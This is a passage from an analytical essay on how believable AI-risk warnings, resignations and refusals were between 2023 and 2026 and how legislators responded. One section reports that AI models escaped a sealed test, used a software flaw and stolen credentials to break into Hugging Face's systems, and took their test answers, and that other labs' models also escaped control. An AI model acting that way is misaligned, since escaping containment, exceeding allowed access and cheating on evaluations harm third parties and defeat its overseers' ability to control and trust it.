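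Many people of 75 retire whether or not they are afraid of anything, so Hinton's departure alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of concern. His remarks on leaving are better evidence. He said he regretted his life's work, which belittled his own achievements, and he had no obvious reason to do that insincerely. He might have enjoyed the attention, but he was already one of the most famous people in the field. He softened his statement of regret by adding that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

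Hinton's departure was probably persuasive mostly because it let him speak freely. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and said, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," as Fast Company Middle East reported. In March, while still employed there, he had already told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that people had to think hard about how to control systems that could improve themselves. After he left, his audience no longer had to wonder whether he was weighing such remarks against Google's interests.

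Unlike giving up money, a resignation can add credibility even if the person loses nothing by it, because it can remove a reason to mislead people. It also makes praise for the former employer more believable. Hinton said that Google had "acted very responsibly", and that his good opinion of the company would be much more credible now that he had left. He denied leaving in order to criticise it, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Google thanked him for his work and repeated its commitment to a responsible approach.

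Many other well-known people were warning about AI that spring, including the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. But *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (Associated Press, 2023) observed that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention. Hinton had an insider's knowledge of AI and, from May, was independent of Google.

### The extinction statement

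Hinton was among the first people to see the Center for AI Safety's statement. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the statement went to a few eminent experts and then reached several of the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. Roose counted more than 350 signers on 30 May.

The Center for AI Safety listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with three Turing Award winners, the computer scientists who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Confirming signers individually was safer than relying on an open web form. No leader of Meta signed. Musk and Wozniak, the pause letter's best-known supporters, weren't on the list at launch either.

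The three chief executives probably risked very little by signing. All three had met President Biden that month to talk about regulation, and Altman had already told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". Employees of these companies who signed were agreeing with their bosses, so their signatures were weak evidence of concern. However, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. If he was right, at least some of them felt they were risking their reputations.

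Hendrycks thought a long list of proposed measures would dilute the message, but omitting the list also made it easier for executives to sign. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarked drily that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced but did drop the call for a pause.

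This contrast is awkward for the executives, who signed the statement, which required no sacrifice from their companies, but not the letter, which asked for a pause. But it doesn't prove that they were unworried. A frightened executive might also refuse to pause if they expected less careful rivals to carry on, and the Future of Life Institute itself thought that AI companies privately wanted a pause but felt unable to stop alone. Worried and unworried executives could therefore be expected to act in much the same way, so their choices in spring 2023 are weak evidence of what they believed.

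### Publicity and regulatory capture

The suspicion that the warnings were advertising predates the extinction statement. Brian Merchant, a columnist for the Los Angeles Times, wrote in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI" served Altman's marketing strategy. Meyer similarly argued that the statement made the technology sound powerful while leaving the companies' options open.

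A second charge was that the executives wanted to shape regulation in their own favour. Critics call an industry's influence over the rules meant to restrain it regulatory capture. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this to the way social media companies had asked for regulation and then gained a say in the laws. The center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding.

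The capture charge is worth taking seriously because Altman supported making developers of the largest models register for a government licence, which a large company can usually afford more easily than a small one. But someone who sincerely thought these models were dangerous might well ask for the same thing.

The usual reply is that many signers had no such interest. The environmental campaigner Bill McKibben had no AI product to sell, and signing risked drawing attention away from climate change. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might deal with one of these problems in time. Hinton had just given up his position in the industry. Meta's leaders did not sign, which is also hard to explain under the publicity theory, since Meta had as much reason as its rivals to make AI sound powerful. But it may have had its own commercial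 reasons for staying out.

This reply works for the list as a whole but not for the executives on it. McKibben's independence shows that a person could sign without wanting to promote an AI company, but it doesn't show why Altman signed. An observer has to judge the executives separately from the other signatories, and can conclude almost nothing about them from their signatures alone.

Some academics thought both documents exaggerated what AI could do and distracted people from existing harms. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained that the pause letter was "dripping with" AI hype and misused her paper, the first work it cited. The paper had warned about the concentration of power and damage to the information people rely on, not about AI that was too powerful. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted that the long-term concerns were valid but said people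 had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present dangers. These objections concern the warnings' content and possible effects, and would apply even if the signers were entirely sincere.

Senators also raised the problem of self-interest. At a hearing on 25 July 2023, Josh Hawley pressed Anthropic's Dario Amodei about Google's investment in the company, which Amodei agreed was roughly $300 million for at least a 10 percent stake. Bengio argued at the hearing that many academic researchers have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect, which makes them "a very good yardstick". Academics have some self-interest too, since Bengio also asked for much more money for safety research. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate, and he wanted private citizens to have a right to sue as a check on this.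 The senators evidently thought they could take an AI executive's warning seriously without trusting the company to write the rules.

### What officials did and which warning they cited

The extinction statement was the easiest of the three to quote, and two European leaders quoted it in full. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, did so in her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, assured the public within days of the statement that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and he read the statement out in a speech on 26 October. These were only remarks, though von der Leyen also used her speech to propose an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel.

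The pause letter had a more mixed reception. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published their own letter. They thought parts of the pause letter were alarmist but agreed with its core message, and they asked von der Leyen and President Biden to call a global summit on AI. The Future of Life Institute also reported that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the pause letter to urge governments to move faster on the agency's AI ethics principles.

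The US Senate had begun holding hearings on AI before any of the three warnings. Its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held one on 8 March, two weeks before the date on the pause letter (see the committee's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The better-known hearing, at which Altman testified, took place on 16 May, a little over two weeks after the news about Hinton. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), three senators made opening statements, and none of them mentioned Hinton or the pause letter. Blumenthal began by playing a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The hearing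 was still connected to the pause letter through Gary Marcus, a signer who testified alongside Altman, and through a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute that Blumenthal entered into the record.

By the hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal was talking about extinction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records him telling the witnesses that they had given "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, including "potentially even human extinction", and that many other experts had mentioned the same threat. The three witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, had all signed the extinction statement, so Blumenthal may well have had it in mind. But he didn't name it, and he said that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced people's nightmares.

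Amodei gave far more detail in that testimony than a signature could, describing six months of work with biosecurity experts. They had found that existing AI tools could supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that systems two or three years later would supply them all. He also said that Anthropic had briefed government officials, all of whom found the results disquieting.

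Blumenthal was less receptive to the pause. He said some experts had written that AI development should stop for a time, but "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. His remarks show that the letter's main request, or one very like it, had reached the senator leading the Judiciary Committee's hearings on AI.

The year's most prominent discussion of the subject was the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most advanced AI models. The declaration was not binding and did not cite the extinction statement. The statement may not have prompted the summit. Sunak announced the summit in June, about a week after the statement came out, but he had already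 discussed existential threats from AI with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before they publicly signed the statement.

A newspaper article may also have influenced Sunak's plan for an international panel of AI experts, which he announced at the summit. *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023) pointed out that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had proposed a similar body in the Financial Times a few weeks earlier.

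Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, wrote a briefing for a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December. She did not mention any of the three warnings, but objected to a widely read April article about "God-like AI" and compared the alarm to earlier fears that a particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Though sceptical, she conceded that politicians cannot know which experts are right and should therefore prepare for the possibility. She proposed an institute to watch for the arrival of human-level AI, much as astronomers listen for signals from other civilisations.

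Few formal proposals addressed the danger the signers had described. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms from lawsuits over what users post. Blumenthal credited the idea to witnesses at earlier hearings. In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on issues such as security testing. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

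Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said it had opened up debate but had brought neither a pause nor regulation in the United States. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's collection of comments from signers, Marcus wrote, "No new laws have passed," and complained that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities. The first binding American measure came a month later, on 30 October, when Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

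### Why the effects are so hard to separate

The Future of Life Institute said that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and listed the Senate hearings, White House meetings and a tougher draft of the EU's AI Act among the events that followed. The order of events does not show that the letter caused them. The Senate had already held a hearing, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Russell also credited the letter. In September he wrote that humanity and its governments had been "out of the office" when the warnings arrived and had returned after the pause letter. He had made the same joke in the Senate in July, without saying what had brought them back.

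ChatGPT is at least as good an explanation. OpenAI released it in November 2022 and followed it with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the pause letter. Hawley and Blumenthal both cited ChatGPT when explaining their interest.

The same models also help explain the warnings. Bengio told the Senate that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and led him and other leading researchers to expect human-level AI much sooner. Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared that same month. If rapid progress in AI alarmed researchers and politicians at the same time, political interest would have risen after the warnings even if no politician had read them.

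Citations partly solve this problem, since an official who quotes a warning must at least have come across it. Officials cited the extinction statement most, the pause letter second, and Hinton's departure least. But a sentence is easier to quote than a resignation, and a politician who has already decided to act may look for a quotation afterwards, so we can't conclude from citations that signatures influence politicians more than departures do.

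Each warning also added to the influence of the others. Bengio and Russell advised on the pause letter, signed the extinction statement and then testified to the Senate, so a senator persuaded by them in July could have been responding to the letter, the statement or the testimony. The Center for AI Safety's press release named Hinton first, four weeks after newspapers around the world reported that he had left Google to speak freely. Politicians' interest in the statement probably came partly from their interest in him.

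## Resignations and refusals from 2024 to early 2026

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he put most of his family's wealth at risk to stay free to criticise the company, whereas Geoffrey Hinton had little to lose by leaving Google in 2023. Kokotajlo's case and the other departures from OpenAI that spring led to letters from Congress, a hearing and proposals for new laws. Most of these dealt with employees' right to speak, and none would have slowed the development of AI.

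### Jan Leike's complaint

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, shortly after Ilya Sutskever did, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg). He added that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised 20 percent of its computing resources to such work.

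Leike's complaint about computing power was more useful to outsiders than a general warning, because he was in a position to know and the company could confirm or deny it. He joined Anthropic the same month, so he can't have gone long without a salary, and the move gave critics a reason to suspect him of running down a competitor. The move also suggests that he objected more to how OpenAI was building advanced AI than to anyone building it at all.

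Other people left without giving a reason. William Saunders, who had worked on superalignment, resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that, by August, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Many departures from one kind of work are better evidence of concern than a single unexplained one, but people may also leave a team because its leaders have gone or the company has lost interest in its work.

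OpenAI's exit agreement makes former employees' silence even harder to interpret. It barred people who signed from criticizing the company or admitting that the agreement existed, according to Kelsey Piper's reporting, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Most people who left signed it. Jeremy Schlatter, an early employee, had to ask OpenAI for permission to say that it had released him from his promise.

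But pressures other than money may have done more to keep people quiet. Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and later founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality rules, the companies' informal power over researchers and the wish to be seen as a neutral expert discouraged criticism more.

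### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022. He resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI smarter than humans. He then had 60 days to sign the exit agreement or lose his vested equity.

Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, put the equity at about $1.7 million, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put it at about $2 million. The shares were hard to value because OpenAI was private and controlled when people could sell. In at least two share sales, it had let current employees sell up to $10 million of stock but capped former employees at $2 million.

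The share of Kokotajlo's wealth at stake is a better measure of his sacrifice than the dollar amount. On the forum LessWrong, the user simeon_c proposed raising money to repay some of his loss. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was probably worth at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. When another reader asked what he meant, he confirmed that refusing had left the family with about 15 percent of what it would otherwise have had. If the equity was worth $1.7 million, the family had about $2 million with it and $300,000 without it.

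He does not seem to have been looking for fame. In the same discussion, he wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, but that he wasn't sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He also didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

A second former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he turned down a similar offer. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, which he disputes. He says he was about to become entitled to equity worth nearly $1 million and that the company offered it to him if he signed the exit papers. Only his refusal of the money can be evidence of his concerns, because he did not choose to lose his job.

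### What OpenAI changed

Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his decision, and his refusal changed nothing at first. OpenAI came under pressure in mid-May, when Piper described the exit terms in the news outlet Vox just after Leike and Sutskever had left.

Altman confirmed on 18 May that OpenAI's exit papers had included a provision on cancelling equity, but said the company had never used it and that he hadn't known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Five days later, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo kept his shares. According to Quartz, the company also promised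 to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to disparage it, unless the promise was mutual.

Altman's statement that he hadn't known is disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees filed a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, so he may have had an interest in damaging OpenAI, but a false declaration to a court carries legal risks.

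Kokotajlo deserves at most part of the credit for the reversal. Piper had obtained the documents, and OpenAI's current staff had good reason to be angry, since they too would leave one day and much of their wealth was in the same shares. OpenAI might well have backed down even if he had signed, but his refusal gave reporters an example of someone who had taken the threat seriously. The company changed its policy twelve days before the *Right to Warn* letter and two months before any senator wrote to it, so neither letter can have caused the change.

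### Why a possible loss is informative

Even though Kokotajlo kept the shares, his refusal is evidence of what he believed, and its strength depends on the risk he thought he was taking when he refused.

If he thought there was only a one in five chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his expected loss was $340,000, more than everything else his family owned. The risk was probably worse for him than a certain loss of that amount, because losing 85 percent of one's wealth hurts more than five times as much as losing 17 percent.

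An employee with no wish to criticise OpenAI would give up very little by signing and would keep the shares. Refusing appealed only to someone who highly valued speaking freely, so it meets Spence's condition that a signal must be less worthwhile for people who lack the hidden quality.

How strongly a refusal to sign indicates concern depends on whether leavers believe they could lose their shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of leavers are gravely worried, and that 10 percent of the worried and 0.5 percent of the others would refuse if they thought their shares were at risk. A refusal would then raise the chance that a leaver is worried from 30 percent to about 90 percent. If everyone knew the company wouldn't take the shares, perhaps 60 percent of the worried and 40 percent of the others would refuse, and a refusal would raise the chance to only about 39 percent. OpenAI's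 new policy therefore made it safer to speak but also made later refusals weaker evidence of concern.

The proposal to repay Kokotajlo involves the same trade-off. If donors reliably covered such losses, more people could refuse, but each refusal would be weaker evidence of sincerity. The public would probably still benefit, because it needs former employees' information more than proof that they are sincere.

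There are two reasons for caution in treating Kokotajlo's refusal as evidence of concern about AI. First, the threat may have been legally empty. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo for free, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer can't take back when someone leaves. But Lessig offered his help only after the Vox story, so Kokotajlo could not have relied on it when he refused. Second, the refusal is direct evidence only of how much he valued his freedom to criticise, and someone who simply disliked gagging clauses might have done the same. The link to fear of AI comes from his reasons for resigning.

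### The "Right to Warn" letter

The thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
2. To create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. To support open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
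4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

The statement had only thirteen signers, too few to show what most AI researchers believed. It carried weight because of who signed it. All five OpenAI signers who gave their names had already left the company, and Kokotajlo had just risked his shares for the freedom that the statement's first principle would protect. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also endorsed it.

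The six anonymous signers gave up any chance of fame, which removes one common reason to doubt their sincerity. But hiding their names also reduced the personal risk that would have made their signatures stronger evidence of concern. Their anonymity mainly shows how dangerous they thought it was to sign openly.

Joshua Achiam, then an OpenAI researcher, disagreed that signing the letter was dangerous. He replied that staff had always been free to discuss catastrophic risk in public, with the support of company leaders, as long as they kept confidential information private. If he was right, signing was less risky than it looked. His stronger objection was that the letter's fourth principle would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that colleagues would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Saunders and another signer, Daniel Ziegler, answered that the aim was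 to get companies to build a reporting process good enough that nobody would need to go public.

Even people who signed this letter were not always expressing alarm. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed because he thought any company trying to build such powerful AI should have to earn the public's trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

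The signers' sacrifices also couldn't make up for missing evidence. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. Gazetteer SF described him as equivocating when podcast hosts pressed him for examples. He replied that people could see the danger from public information. A listener could believe he was sincere and still learn little about what he had seen. Platformer raised the same problem in its headline, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

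His example did make it easier for others to come forward. He referred former colleagues to Lessig. About a week after the letter, Lessig had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients, up from 10 the week before. Lessig said his clients still worried about legal liability despite Altman's promise.

### Letters from Congress

Five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with twelve questions. Their footnotes cite news articles about Leike's and Sutskever's resignations and about the *Right to Warn* group, though the senators didn't name any of the people who had left. The letter also followed a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) noted.

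Four of the twelve questions were about employees' ability to raise concerns. For example, the senators asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent promises not to criticise it, and whether it could bar critics from selling their shares. The other eight covered matters such as protection against theft, outside testing and the 20 percent promise that Leike's team had relied on, but the senators didn't ask OpenAI to slow down.

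According to NDTV, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to the senators that the company would keep the 20 percent promise over several years and would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases. The reply created no new legal duty, but the commitments are more embarrassing to break now that the company has repeated them to Congress.

Grassley (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, sent a separate letter on 1 August that cited the *Right to Warn* letter. He also cited a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using illegally restrictive agreements. His three questions concerned those agreements, employees' requests to talk to federal authorities, and investigations by the commission.

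This is good evidence that the insiders had influenced Grassley, but he was already receptive on this subject. He wrote that he had spent more than a decade warning about agreements that silence employees, and his footnotes list letters and statements from 2014 and 2017.

A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI about its whistleblower protections "in order to understand whether federal intervention may be necessary", as quoted in The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

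The Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee then held a hearing with AI insiders on 17 September 2024. Saunders, who had declined to explain his resignation in February, testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI or an investigator could check that claim. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and former employees of Google and Meta.

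### Whistleblower laws

In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from senators of both parties, including Schatz. Grassley and Schatz had each been the lead author of one of the 2024 letters. The bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The *Right to Warn* signers had complained that existing protections did not cover such reports. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. OnLabor, a labour law blog, opens its discussion of the subject with the *Right to Warn* letter and Kokotajlo's equity.

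The bill is a proposal, but California passed a law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, similar to the one proposed in the letter's second principle. But SB 53 doesn't include the fourth and most disputed principle, a right for employees to disclose confidential information to the public.

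It is harder to credit the OpenAI insiders with SB 53 than with Grassley's letter, because the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had put whistleblower protections in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024, before Kokotajlo resigned. SB 1047 would also have required developers of the most powerful models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Kokotajlo and Saunders publicly supported it in August 2024 and criticised OpenAI for opposing it. Newsom vetoed it the following month.

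After making their sacrifices, the same two people supported both protections for employees and stronger controls on AI models, but only the employee protections later became law. One explanation is that whistleblower protection is politically easier, because it costs companies little and similar laws already exist for banking and other industries. SB 53 also includes duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

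However, legislators granted a fair part of the insiders' main request. The *Right to Warn* signers asked for the freedom to speak and did not ask anyone to slow down.

### Mrinank Sharma

Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Several researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit that same week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Officials paid much less attention to Sharma's resignation than to Coxon's, and Lichtenberg notes that neither Sharma's exit nor the earlier ones drew the immediate bipartisan response that followed Coxon's.

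Sharma may have been just as sincere as Kokotajlo. He said he hoped to study poetry, and leaving the industry is better evidence of concern than moving to a competitor. But his letter gave officials little to act on, because he did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failing that a committee could investigate. Kokotajlo could point to a contract clause that senators could ask OpenAI to remove, and Leike could point to a broken promise about computing power.

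His audience was also smaller than Leike's, but audience size can't be the whole explanation, because Leike's was far smaller than Coxon's and Leike's departure was still mentioned in a Senate letter.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon

Anthropic made the most expensive refusal of early 2026. The US government would not accept any restrictions on military use, but Anthropic kept its two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It lost its military contract and received the supply-chain designation.

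The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about these two uses, though it provides little evidence about whether they feared human extinction. They may also have expected some benefit, since taking a stand can please customers and help recruit staff who share the same worries. That makes the refusal a smaller sacrifice than the lost business suggests, but they could not have been sure of these benefits when they refused.

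In "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own employers to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. A company that turns down a military contract loses more if a competitor takes it, and the government then has less reason to compromise. The signers hoped to keep the government from turning to a competitor. Their letter did not prevent the government from penalising Anthropic.

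The government has a serious argument that armed forces need equipment that works as they expect, and that elected officials, not suppliers, are supposed to decide how to use it within the law. A company that can change how its model behaves might do so during an operation it disapproves of. In Anthropic's favor, a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. US law also describes supply-chain risk largely as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or spy on a system, and openly asking for two limits in a contract is very different from sabotage.

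Officials could reach their conclusion without doubting Anthropic's sincerity. The more firmly they believed that the company would act on its principles, the more reason they had to worry about depending on it. Signalling theory explains how a costly act can make someone believable, but it doesn't imply that the audience will like what it learns. The designation is a binding act on the four-grade scale of policy responses, so this refusal drew a stronger response than any of the resignations from 2024 to early 2026, though the response was directed against the company that had refused.

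In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This did not overturn the California ruling, which concerned a separate designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

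## The employees' letter and the Coxon resignation in 2026

The summer of 2026 offers the closest comparison yet between signing a warning about AI risk and quitting a job over that risk. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, who had signed it, resigned from Anthropic. Both acts concerned the same companies and took place during the same Congress. The comparison is still far from a controlled one, because a more alarming event than either had just happened.

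On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test. According to Nolan, two models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took the answers to their cybersecurity test. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had escaped control. In their letters and bills that summer, members of Congress wrote more about these break-ins than about anything employees had signed.

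### What the signers asked for

"Pacing the Frontier" said that AI companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had spoken to many of the signers and that they did not want a pause.

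The letter doesn't mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called this omission "softpedaling" in a critique that thezvi reprinted. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while signers meant human extinction. Thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

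The letter's wording was broad enough for people with different views to sign it. One OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development.

### Who signed, and with whose approval

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison reported 1,324 a few days later, and by mid-September the total was roughly 1,400. About four-fifths of the signers had signed by the end of the first day, many presumably before the letter was public. Anyone who signed before then can't have been copying a published list, though they may have known which colleagues had signed.

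The employees who signed may also have known what their bosses thought. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders. On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask counted the signers from three companies and compared the totals with staff numbers on LinkedIn. thezvi reprinted the figures.

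| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. His signature may have made it easier for staff to follow, but Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so more of them may have agreed with the letter anyway. The figures don't show how much each factor contributed. They are also weak evidence of what the 90 percent of Anthropic's staff who had not signed believed, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people and some employees may not have seen the letter in time.

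thezvi reported endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Google. A Google employee's signature may therefore be slightly better evidence of concern than an Anthropic employee's, even though far fewer Google employees signed.

A missing real name isn't always a sign of fear. The OpenAI employee known online as roon reported signing with a real name, which the organisers replaced with the pseudonym because they thought it was "cooler".

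### What Coxon said, and when people learned what he gave up

Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. But he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* quotes the interview and reproduces his posts.

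On X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

Coxon asked for more than the July signers had, used much plainer language, and blamed particular companies. If politicians reacted more strongly to him than to the letter, the reason could be what he said rather than what he gave up by saying it.

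The timing of the news about his shares also makes it less likely that the sacrifice explains the attention. His posts did not mention that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would begin to vest. Axios first reported this at about 7.15 p.m. in Washington on 9 September, a day after he resigned, when his post already had more than 115 million views. Senators from both parties had reacted that afternoon. Most of the early attention therefore came from people who knew that he had quit but probably not that he had forfeited any shares.

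Coxon's resignation alone may have impressed some people. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, made the likelihood-ratio argument in everyday language when he remarked that most "tech geeks" don't resign over the risk that the technology they are building will end humanity.

### How large the audience was

The published figures for Coxon's audience differ because people recorded them at different times.

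| Post | Views | Time of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Over 115 million | Evening of 9 September 2026 | Axios |
| Coxon | 169 million | By 13 September 2026 | paddo |
| Leike | 6.1 million | Not given | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma | Roughly 1 million | Within 48 hours | Lichtenberg |

The highest figure comes from *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). It fits the trend in news reports, including a count of over 150 million that Bloomberg published in between. All these numbers probably come from the counter X displays on each post.

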